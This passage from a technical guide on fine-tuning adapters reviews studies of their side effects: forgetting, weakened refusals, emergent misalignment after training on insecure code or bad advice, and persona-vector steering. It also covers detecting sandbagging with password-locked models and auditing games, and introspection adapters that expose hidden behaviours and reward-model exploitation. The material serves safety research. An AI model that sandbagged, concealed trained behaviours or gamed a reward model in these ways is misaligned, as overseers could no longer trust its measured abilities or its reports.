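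Larger supervised datasets need more trainable parameters, but capacity in bits is a poor guide to how many. Memorising 5,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 5 million bits, which rank 1 could just about hold. Yet *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* found ranks 8 and 16 clearly too small for one pass over 5,000 examples. The capacity measurements come from training for up to 256,000 steps, whereas one pass over 5,000 examples allows at most 5,000. A rank near 64 is a sensible starting point for a few thousand examples. Hugging Face's guide suggests 256 for supervised training at the usual scale. Full fine-tuning is the better choice when the dataset is close in size to those used for pretraining.

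LoRA should go on all the large matrices, or at least the feed-forward ones. Training should use small batches and a learning rate about ten times the usual rate for full fine-tuning. If the result is poor, the learning rate is the first thing to change. If the training loss still lags and doubling the rank lowers it, the adapter was too small. If doubling the rank changes nothing, the cause is probably the data, the batch size or the reward.

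Serving needs can override all of this. An operator serving one task with heavy traffic should fold the update into the weights. With many tasks, memory limits how many adapters can be held. For Llama 3.1 8B at two bytes per value, 10 GB holds about 60 rank-32 LoRAs, 1,900 rank-1 LoRAs or 38,000 sets of additive vectors. Folding each task's update into its own copy of the model takes 16 GB per task.

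Popular servers such as vLLM and SGLang can run many LoRAs in one batch, while vectors usually need custom code. Very small updates can also need custom code. Morris and colleagues found that vLLM did not accept ranks below 4, so they folded TinyLoRA into the weights before generating each batch of answers. For a rank-1 LoRA, padding the matrices with zeros and raising α to keep α/r the same can get around such a limit without changing the update.

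## Checking what else the adaptation changed

Training very few parameters can still change a model's behaviour a lot. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B to write insecure code. After rank-1 LoRA training, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code far more often than after full fine-tuning on the same examples.

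Ostermann and colleagues compare adaptation methods on eight criteria: reliability, generalisation, specificity, compute efficiency, data efficiency, composability, usability and reversibility. Five are relevant to side effects, and anyone who adapts a model can check them in order.

| Check | What to test | Criterion | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target task | new examples, with the raw answers read | reliability | outputs |
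| Unrelated abilities | the same benchmarks before and after | specificity | outputs |
| Refusals and honesty | several benchmarks for each | specificity | outputs |
| Inputs unlike the training data | open questions on other topics and tasks | generalisation | outputs |
| Module removed or combined | all of the above again | reversibility, composability | outputs and control of the module |
| Movement along a trait's direction | activations before and after | specificity | activations |
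| New directions in the weights | weight matrices before and after | specificity | weights |

The test of the target task comes first because an adapter that has learned nothing will also have no side effects. Drake and Eberstadt saw this at a very low learning rate, where their rank-1 adapter wrote no code and looked perfectly safe. The test of abilities comes before the test of honesty because a model that has become less capable gives more false answers even if it is no less honest.

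Each result needs two comparisons, one with the model before adaptation and one with a control adapter. The control is trained with the same settings and prompts but on harmless answers, so it separates the effect of the answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained controls like this for 12 of their 13 harmful datasets.

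### Forgetting

Fine-tuning often makes a model worse at things it could already do, which researchers call forgetting. The best-known comparison, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), trained Llama 2 7B on programming or mathematics and measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science. Guessing would average about 33 percent.

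After training on programming questions and answers, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4 percent and the rank-64 LoRA model scored 50.9 percent, but the rank-64 model had also learned less programming. At rank 256, LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. In mathematics, the two ended with almost the same score, 56.7 percent for rank-256 LoRA and 55.9 percent for full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Forgetting generally grew with longer training and higher rank, so it is worth testing several checkpoints, not only the last.

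One adaptation method can cause less forgetting than another and still cause a lot. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA lost a substantial part of the model's earlier ability. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for that ability preserved about 4 percentage points of it, but stronger penalties slowed learning of the new task.

### New singular directions

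Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause of forgetting in the weights. They used singular value decomposition, the same split into directions and strengths that TinyLoRA starts from, written here as a sum of steps:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each step measures how much of the input lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by the strength σᵢ, and writes the result along the direction uᵢ. The steps with the largest strengths most affect the matrix's output.

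Full fine-tuning mostly adjusts the existing steps slightly. LoRA often adds strong steps whose directions resemble none of the old ones, and Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. A direction u counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity with every original direction is below some threshold ε:

maxᵢ cos(u, uᵢ) < ε

This is possible even though the original directions together span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction spread evenly over all 4,096 of the original directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

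After LoRA training at ranks up to 256, Llama 2 7B had intruders among the ten strongest directions of its matrices. It had none at rank 2,048 and almost none after full fine-tuning. Forgetting increased with the number of intruders, with a rank correlation of 0.97 in RoBERTa, a small older model, and 0.59 in Llama. The number of intruders had no clear relation to accuracy on the new task.

Correlations like these could reflect longer training, so Shuttleworth and colleagues also intervened. They multiplied the strength of the strongest intruder in each matrix by λ and left everything else unchanged. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1 percent. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. The intruders therefore cause some of the forgetting, and the model performs the new task almost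 as well when they are weakened.

Counting intruder dimensions requires no data, and of two adapters that do equally well on the task, the one with fewer has probably forgotten less. Holding α at 8 instead of raising it to twice the rank produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting at the same task accuracy. With large learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

### Refusals and honesty

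Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data has another purpose. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on answers that were either sycophantic or full of invented facts. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 8 percent of the requests after training on the sycophantic answers and 61 percent after training on the invented facts. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 48 and 91 percent.

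For honesty, Domingues and colleagues score deception, hallucination and sycophancy separately, along with five other kinds of bad behaviour. They express each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in half of the test cases before training and in 70 percent afterwards, Δ is 0.4. The evaluation counts a refusal as a good answer to a harmful request, but excludes refusals on factual questions because a refusal can't be true or false.

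One study trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for eight open models. Averaged over 13 datasets, Gemma 4 31B had a mean shift of only 0.08 across eight behaviours but a shift of 0.43 on deception, which the mean alone would have hidden. Ministral 3 14B had the largest mean shift, 0.57, but it also lost 6.7 points on ability benchmarks and became much less coherent, so some of its apparent dishonesty may just be mistakes.

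Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. Domingues and colleagues point out that most of its layers replace standard attention with a different mechanism, which their adapters did not modify. The result may therefore be due more to the adapters' limited coverage than to any robustness of the model.

### Harm that spreads to unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to roughly 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it advised violence as a way to make quick money. This spread of harmful behavior from narrow training to unrelated answers is called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the code was secure, or when the prompt presented the insecure code as educational.

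Turner, Soligo and others showed in the same year that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on datasets that included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, rebuilt the experiment with 6,000 pairs of risky and safe financial answers and again saw misalignment jump early in training. Their rank-1 adapter used α = 256. By the standard formula, this multiplies BA by 256, compared with 2 for the rank-32 adapter they also tested, so an update with very few parameters can still be strong.

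Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 6,000 insecure programs at different ranks and sampled 800 answers to eight open questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that another model judged both harmful and coherent. Each percentage comes from one training run.

| Method | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3 |
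| Full fine-tuning | 0.1 |

In four more runs, rank 32 averaged 3.4 percent and full fine-tuning 0.3. One of the four rank-32 runs showed no effect.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure programming as a separate skill, so it instead strengthens a general tendency to do harm that the model already has. Rank may not be the whole explanation, because the rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data more closely. The pattern also didn't appear in the 7B and 14B versions of the model, where the rate stayed at or below about 2 percent at every rank. With bad medical advice, where the harm is explicit, harmful behavior spread widely under both methods, at 25 percent for rank-32 LoRA and 22 percent for full fine-tuning. So neither a small adapter nor full fine-tuning is reliably safer.

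### Choosing the test questions

Most studies use the eight questions from the original work. Domingues and colleagues found that the rate on these questions tracks the average size of the change well (a rank correlation of 0.84) but gives little information about the kind of change. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. In their experiments, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions but had become more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18.

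Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested where the harm spreads. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) and trained LoRA adapters on one combination at a time. Harm spread more to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. It also appeared more often on prompts that leave room for a sensible-sounding bad answer. Requests for financial advice are therefore a better test of an adapter trained to give medical advice than requests to summarise medical articles.

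A tester with access to a model's activations may be able to predict which questions will draw misaligned answers after fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards.

Tests of refusal cannot replace such questions. Rao and colleagues also ran StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, on their misaligned models and saw no strong signal, because the models had changed mainly in how they answered harmless questions. The test should also include prompts that resemble the training data. Domingues and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which some attempted repairs only hid the problem, so that the models passed the standard questions but misbehaved when the context contained certain triggers.

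### A direction shared between fine-tuned models

A contrastive vector computed from a misaligned model's harmful and good answers gives a direction for harmful behaviour. If every harmful fine-tune moved the model along the same direction, one known case would be enough to screen all new adapters, and removing the direction would repair the harmful ones. Soligo, Turner and others supported this idea in 2025 by taking a direction from a rank-1 fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B and also removing it from two other fine-tunes of the same model.

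Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap in Qwen2.5-32B. After correcting for the directions in which all activations vary, the insecure-code and medical directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and directions from the other pairs of datasets had similarities of 0.03 to 0.12. Directions from repeated training on the same insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Removing the medical model's own direction at its most effective layers cut harmful answers from 21.4 to 9.8 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model did not help.

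A detector built from one known case could therefore miss another. The most effective repair uses the model's own direction. Estimating that direction requires a good number of the model's harmful answers, so someone must already have caught the problem by looking at outputs. One of Drake and Eberstadt's training runs produced too few harmful answers to estimate a direction.

The sign of the movement is also an unreliable warning. LoRA training on insecure code moved the instruct model towards the harmful direction on one set of texts but slightly away from it on an independent set, though less far away than full fine-tuning did. Comparisons with a control adapter are more trustworthy than a fixed threshold.

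More training may be a simpler repair. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned models on good answers from a single combination of topic and task, and nearly every combination brought the misalignment rate close to zero. Rao and colleagues repaired their model with only 40 examples, after which it seemed harder to misalign again. But their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once they matched the lengths, the repaired model could become misaligned again. Showing that a repair lasts therefore requires length-matched data and a second attempt to misalign the model.

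### Measuring and preventing a shift in character

Persona vectors extend this approach to named traits. In 2025 work from Anthropic, Chen, Arditi and others found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination by contrasting the answers a model writes when prompted to show each trait with those it writes when prompted to suppress it. The method therefore doesn't require a misaligned model, and the vectors can be found before any fine-tuning.

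To measure a shift, a tester runs the same texts through the model before and after fine-tuning, takes the average change in activations, Δh, and computes how far it goes along the trait's vector v:

shift = (Δh · v) / ‖v‖

With v = (2, −1, 0) and Δh = (1, −1, 2), the shift is 3/2.24 = 1.34. The large change in the third entry doesn't count because it is unrelated to the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the original finding that these vectors both predict and control the shifts in character that narrow fine-tuning produces.

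The vector can also help prevent a shift. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains this method, usually called preventative steering. Suppose the training answers pull activations 3 units along the sycophancy vector. Normally the weights learn to produce all 3 units. If the trainer adds those 3 units to the activations during training, the weights need to learn little of the shift. The trainer removes the vector after training.

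Chen and Arditi recommended adding a trait's vector during fine-tuning rather than subtracting it when the model is in use, because adding it during fine-tuning preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang and colleagues checked what else this method changed. They fine-tuned three models on data that showed a trait, adding the trait's vector at strengths from 0 to 3. Models fine-tuned without the vector scored between 89 and 100 percent for the trait.

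| Model and trait | Trait at c = 3 | HarmBench compliance at c = 0 | HarmBench compliance at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

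MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points over each range of strengths, so the method preserves general ability. It was only partly successful at best against the traits, and the hallucination vector affected refusals much more than hallucination. The change in refusals was mostly an improvement in these runs, but Tang and colleagues report compliance only for unsafe prompts, so the models may also have begun to refuse harmless ones.

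The benchmarks also gave conflicting results. With the sycophancy vector in Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench showed no change, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67 to 61 percent, an improvement, and compliance with unsafe prompts from XSTest rose from 42 to 59 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little, but a tester who had used only one of these benchmarks could have concluded that safety was unchanged, better or worse, depending on the benchmark.

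Reversing the sign can make harmful answers more common. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the harmful direction while fully fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and harmful answers rose from 24 to 50 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19 to 28 percent in the 32B model. Subtracting random directions of the same size did not raise the rate. This is consistent with the example above, where the weights have to supply 6 units to fit the same data if the trainer subtracts 3.

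Inoculation prompting is a less risky option, at least for insecure code. It involves openly asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, then leaving that request out when the model is used. In Drake and Eberstadt's test, it reduced the share of harmful answers from 4.75 percent to zero.

Persona vectors also have limits as monitors. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that a trait's vector changes when a prompt gives the model a different character. A vector from the default assistant may therefore work less well once the model has left that role, which is when a monitor matters most. Drake and Eberstadt built a vector with Chen's procedure and could induce harmful answers by adding it, but removing it from the medical model did not reduce them, so a vector that can cause a behaviour isn't necessarily the one a particular fine-tune relies on.

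### Removing and combining modules

Removing a separate module restores the original model exactly. This is quick to check, because the model should give the same token probabilities with the module off as it did before the adaptation. If the operator has merged the update into 16-bit weights, subtracting it leaves rounding errors, and only a saved copy is sure to restore the original. The same applies to *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which turns a steering vector into permanent rank-1 edits of selected attention heads and neurons. At equal performance on other tasks, it improved safety 17.2 percent more than the best steering method did, but the operator can no longer just turn the vector down.

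Combined modules need new tests because they were trained separately. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA into the weights before starting the next. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. Although LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning after a single task, it lost earlier skills faster over the sequence, especially at low ranks. The researchers recommend keeping adapters separate.

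Additive vectors can also interfere with each other. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined persona vectors in pairs and found that they weakened each other only when steering could easily change both traits. Traits that the model showed by default stayed stable.

Ostermann and colleagues rate the main methods on these points as follows.

| Method | Specificity | Composability | Reversibility |
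|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | poor | poor | poor |
| Bottleneck adapters, soft prompts, LoRA | mixed | good | good |
| Additive vectors | good | mixed | good |

The reversibility ratings follow from how the methods work, but the specificity ratings have a weaker basis. LoRA's specificity rating rests on the 2021 paper that introduced it, which predates the work on intruder dimensions and emergent misalignment. The good rating for contrastive vectors relies on studies from 2023 and 2024, one of which found a loss of 2 to 4 percent on MMLU. Tang's results show that refusals can change a lot while MMLU stays flat, so that rating reflects effects on general knowledge better than effects on safety. LoRA's good rating for composability comes from newer work on merging independently trained adapters, but Ostermann and colleagues themselves call combining several LoRAs cleanly challenging.

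## Using small adapters to examine a model

A model may have an ability that no tester has found the right prompt for. Instead of searching for the right words, testers can train a soft prompt by gradient descent, and its length roughly measures how hard the ability is to reach. A fine-tuned model may also have picked up habits that nobody thought to test for. An introspection adapter, which is a LoRA that makes the model describe its own learned behaviour, can help reveal them.

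### Counting the tokens a behaviour needs

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, trains soft prompts of several lengths to produce a behaviour and records how well each one works. Let L(M, D, n) be the loss of a model M on new examples of a task D, after training a soft prompt of n tokens. If a loss of T counts as success, the conditional distance is the shortest length that achieves it:

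C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

A distance of 1 means that a single vector is enough to produce the behaviour, so the behaviour is easy to reach. If no soft prompt of any length produces it, it may be impossible to reach through the model's input.

Many tasks have no natural value of T. For these, Nordby looks for the point of saturation, where one more token improves the loss by no more than a small amount ε:

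S(M, D) = min { n : L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε }

(The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, which would make any improvement count as saturation.)

LoRA would often reach a lower loss than a soft prompt, but it changes the computation inside the model and might add an ability the model didn't have, whereas a soft prompt changes only the input. Nordby counts it as an advantage that training a soft prompt requires the model's weights, because people who can only send text can't use the method to bring out dangerous behaviour.

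In some tasks, the right behaviour depends on conditions that vary between examples, such as the strength of two chess players. In these tasks, a small feed-forward network computes each vector of the soft prompt from the conditions, and training adjusts this network instead of the vector.

### Results in language, pathfinding and chess

Nordby ran nearly all the experiments on Pythia models, a family of small language models released for research. The table shows the 410-million-parameter model's loss at different prompt lengths, except for chess, where the largest model tested had 160 million parameters.

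| Task | No prompt | 1 token | 4 tokens | 16 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict ordinary text | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeat a 1-token string | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a 5-token string | 17.3 | 2.24 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.024 |
| Repeat a 9-token string | 15.5 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.002 |
| Skip 8 tokens ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
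| Find a path on a board | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

The first row is a control. Pythia had already trained on this task with this kind of text, so a soft prompt should not help, and it didn't. A clear improvement could have meant that the model normally predicts text less well than it can.

In the pathfinding task, the model reads a small grid with some blocked squares and must write the moves from one marked square to another, or state that no route exists. Most of the improvement came from the first four tokens. The results give only the loss, not how many of the model's routes reached the goal.

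Chess needed far more tokens. If a loss of 1.0 counts as success, the shortest successful prompt had 256 tokens for the 160-million-parameter model and 512 for the 70-million-parameter model, which agrees with Lester and colleagues' finding that larger models need shorter prompts. Even the best model in the chess test struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby concludes that the models probably had no significant chess ability, and that the long prompts improved surface features such as the format of the moves. The notation used in the test might also have kept the models from using what they had learned about chess, so neither a falling loss nor a long prompt establishes how much chess ability a model had before the prompt was trained.

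Nordby also measured how far a soft prompt can reverse fine-tuning. The chat version of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, predicts ordinary text slightly worse than the pretrained version. Giving each version a 64-token soft prompt shrank the gap by about two thirds. The prompted chat model still tended to write dialogue, but it was more likely to comply with questionable requests.

### Whether a model can hide from gradient descent

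A future model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, but Nordby argues that this would not work against soft prompts. Neural networks can be trained only because backpropagation can compute how the output changes with each number inside them. The same calculation gives a gradient for the soft prompt's vectors, and it passes through whatever part of the model suppresses the ability being tested. Nordby therefore concludes that "a differentiable model cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts".

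A gradient describes only the effect of a small change from the current position, so having one doesn't guarantee that training will find a successful soft prompt. Suppose a model does well only when its input contains a password and treats all other strings alike. The password's embeddings would make a successful soft prompt if the prompt were long enough and in the right place. But the loss could be almost flat everywhere else, leaving gradient descent with little to guide it. Soft prompt training also adjusts only a few vectors, whereas the original training could change every weight in the model.

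Some of Nordby's runs clearly failed to find the best prompt. With a 16-token prompt, the largest model did worse at repeating five tokens than at repeating nine. On pathfinding, a 64-token prompt did worse than a 16-token one, although it has more trainable parameters. Nordby blames unstable training and limited computing power, which stopped most runs before they converged. Liu and colleagues had similar trouble with prompt tuning on T0-3B.

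Some obstacles would remain even with better optimisation. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* constructs sets of examples that a given single transformer layer can't memorise with a prompt of any length. Genewein and colleagues found that LoRA solved their two-coin problem but a soft prompt did not, even with 25 vectors instead of 6. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) summarises this line of work as showing that a soft prompt can make a model solve a new task only if the model already contains the circuits to do so. A behaviour can therefore have an infinite conditional distance even though a small change to the weights would produce it.

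### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Success with an adapter is also ambiguous, because the model may already have been able to do the task or training may have taught it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model can translate French words if it does so when asked to imitate a professional translator, but if the prompt has to include a French–English dictionary, the prompt has supplied the ability. People can't read a soft prompt, so they can't check whether it contains the equivalent of a dictionary.

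An adapter's size can sometimes rule this out, as it did for the 26-byte update that improved a model's school mathematics, but Nordby's chess prompts were much larger. In the 70-million-parameter model, each prompt token has 512 entries and its own small network with 128 hidden units, for a total of about 66,000 trained values. The longest prompt had 1,024 tokens, or about 68 million trained values, nearly as many as the model itself. Training used 28 million tokens of chess games, which gave these networks plenty of chess to learn.

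A tester can repeat the adapter training on a copy of the model with random weights, which has no learned abilities to bring out. Genewein and colleagues trained a soft prompt of six vectors (768 values in total) for an untrained transformer with a single attention layer. With this prompt, the network predicted tosses of coins with unknown bias almost as well as the best possible rule, but its predictions quickly got worse beyond 50 tosses, the length used in training. The same procedure had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, an older type of network.

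*Probing via Prompting* (2022) used the same control, a model with random weights, for prefixes that test what a language model has learned about language. The prefixes did better than separately trained classifiers on the pretrained model and worse on the random one, which suggests that their performance came mostly from the pretrained weights. But this control can't fully rule out that training the prefix taught the model the ability, because a pretrained model without the ability may still be much easier to teach than a random network.

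A tester could also calculate a soft prompt's excess description length (EDL), a measure from Donoway and colleagues that ignores memorised noise. If the correct answers are random coin flips, encoding each one takes about one bit before the model has trained on it, and encoding a new answer still takes one bit afterwards. The EDL is then about zero, even if the model has memorised every example.

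Donoway and colleagues show that a single training example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data, so a small number of examples is less conclusive than it seems.

### Models with an ability behind a password

These methods are easiest to check on a model whose hidden ability is known in advance. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning a strong model on two kinds of examples. The model learned to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn the exact string. The password reveals the hidden ability, which the researchers then tried to recover without using the password.

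Ordinary fine-tuning was very effective at recovering the models' hidden performance. The tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information. When trained on mediocre demonstrations from Llama 7B, the models performed better than Llama 7B but did not fully recover their hidden performance. A tester who relies on a weaker model's demonstrations may therefore underestimate a stronger model.

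As a control, Greenblatt and colleagues used the weak model's own answers as demonstrations. These answers can't teach a better method, but they still slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks. Disturbing the lock can therefore improve performance by itself, though much less than good demonstrations do.

Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, also often worked, provided the locked model sometimes produced a correct answer. It mostly recovered the ability in programming and code criticism. It did much worse in mathematics when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves such problems.

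These locks may have been easy to remove with more fine-tuning because fine-tuning had installed them. In a small test with 18-million-parameter transformers, models trained with a lock from the start could still be unlocked, but needed two to four times as many examples. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) later used a harder test, with a password-locked model further trained so that its internal activations, as well as its answers, differ when the password is absent.

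In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could tell sandbagging models from honest ones. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared two sandbagging models, which were password-locked, and three harmless models with distracting habits. A second team acted as auditors. Using transcripts, prompts and measurements of activations, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

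The auditors fine-tuned each model on one correct answer from Claude. This exposed Cedar, which sandbagged on many tasks. Oak sandbagged only on a set of hacking puzzles, and the auditors ran out of time before they could train on those. In a later test, one demonstration raised Oak's score by 35 points. The password that removes Oak's lock raised it by only 13 points, so most of the gain from the demonstration came from something other than unlocking the model.

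Harmless models improved as well. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the auditors wrongly suspected it. In noughts and crosses, a single demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves. The models had learned from the one example, and testing them against a less predictable opponent would have shown this.

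Testing the model on a different task from the one it was trained on can miss a selective sandbagger and can make an honest model look like a sandbagger. The reason for using this control is that a mathematics solution can't teach programming. In the experiments of Greenblatt and colleagues, training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. In the auditing game, however, Oak showed almost no improvement on its hidden task after training on others. An honest reference model also gained 10 points on general reasoning questions after training on one programming answer.

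The most useful comparison is with a similar model that is known to be honest and is trained in exactly the same way, though the 10-point gains show that even this comparison can be noisy. Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers simply train a model on demonstrations of each evaluation task before measuring it. If the aim is to find out how dangerous the model could be, it matters less whether the training revealed a hidden ability or taught a new one.

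All these unlocking experiments changed the weights. They support the idea that gradient descent can undo a lock, given a good demonstration or a usable reward. Nordby makes the stronger claim that changing the input is enough. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that an ability behind a password may be easier to bring out than one that a model hides for other reasons, because the locking process trains the strong answers directly.

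### Training a model to report what it has learned

All the tests so far require the tester to choose a behaviour first. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a fine-tuned model to describe its unusual behaviour when asked. Their method extends Diff Interpretation Tuning (Goel and others, 2025) to larger models and more varied behaviours.

The procedure starts with many fine-tuned copies of one base model M, usually Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each copy has its own LoRA update, Δᵢ, and a known behaviour. One downplays the risk of fire, another brings up tidal pools in any context, and another adds mistakes when asked to correct spelling. To make the training data for a copy, the researchers prompted the base model to show the behaviour, then removed the prompt and kept only answers that showed it. They made 682 copies in eight categories. Some combine a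 harmful habit with harmless ones, so the most obvious habit is not always the most important.

The second step trains a single LoRA, A, across these copies. In each training step, the researchers load several copies, ask general questions such as "Are there unique behaviors you display only on specific prompts?", and train A to produce a first-person description of the known behaviour. For a question x and a correct description y, the loss is

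−log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

M and Δᵢ stay fixed. Every copy gets the same adapter, so the model can only give different descriptions for different copies by using the effects of Δᵢ.

After this step, the adapter still produces many plausible but false reports. The last step reduces them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers hold back a tenth of the behaviours, let the adapter describe those copies, and have another model score each report from 1 to 10. A preferred report y⁺ scores at least 7, and a rejected report y⁻ scores at least 2 points less. They also pair true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. DPO then minimises

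−log σ(β [log (p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log (p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

Here p₀ is the probability before this stage, β is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the probability of the preferred report, relative to its starting value, increases more than that of the rejected one. A finished adapter works on new fine-tunes of the same base model without further training.

### What the reports revealed

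The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattering users or quietly promoting a country's interests. All had been trained not to admit the behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model with one auditing tool at a time and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 59 percent of runs with the introspection adapter, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool and 44 percent for the best tool that reads a model's internal activations.

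Without the agent, the adapter gave a correct report at least once for 50 of the 56 models. This is a generous standard, because all the other reports on a model can be wrong, and an auditor who doesn't know the truth has to work out which to believe.

The adapter also detected some behaviours unlike those in its training. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on nine models fine-tuned to answer harmful requests written in cipher but behave normally in plain language. A second model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses. In 57.8 percent of runs, these included the loss of refusals, which was guessed at least once for seven of the nine models. The reports never mentioned a cipher.

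Another test used a model trained to exploit the flaws of a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of human judges. The trained model had 52 habits that supposedly earned high scores from the reward model. Across 100 general questions, it reported 16 of these habits with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 had never been directly demonstrated in its training. But the model never stated the goal that connected the habits, which was to get high scores from the reward model. The adapter's training had paired each model with a description that usually covered only one behaviour and did not explain the reason for it.

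On Cedar and Oak, 33.0 percent of reports claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8 percent for AuditBench models that don't sandbag, so a single claim is weak evidence. If one model in ten sandbags, a claim raises the probability that a given model does from 10 to about 19 percent. The reports also got the details wrong. They typically named a subject and a missing password, in the same form as the adapter's training examples.

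Shenoy and colleagues say this result provides a signal where existing methods had found none, but training on one demonstration had already exposed Cedar in the original game. They acknowledge that Cedar and Oak may resemble the adapter's training models in ways unrelated to sandbagging, and that they had no harmless fine-tunes of the same base model for comparison.

### Whether the adapter elicits self-knowledge

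Larger models gave better reports. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy on new behaviours from familiar categories rose from 37.7 percent with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 percent with 14 billion. Without the adapter, accuracy stayed below 10 percent at every size. Training on more categories also raised accuracy on familiar categories, from 20.5 percent with one category to 64.4 percent with seven in the 14-billion-parameter model. On AuditBench, the same model reached only 10.0 percent with five categories and did not improve with more.

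Very small adapters also work. Adding one trained vector at a single layer of the 14-billion-parameter model multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.4. A rank-1 LoRA at one layer performed 69 percent as well as a rank-16 LoRA on all layers. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information was already available in the fine-tuned models and that the adapter mainly gets the models to report it.

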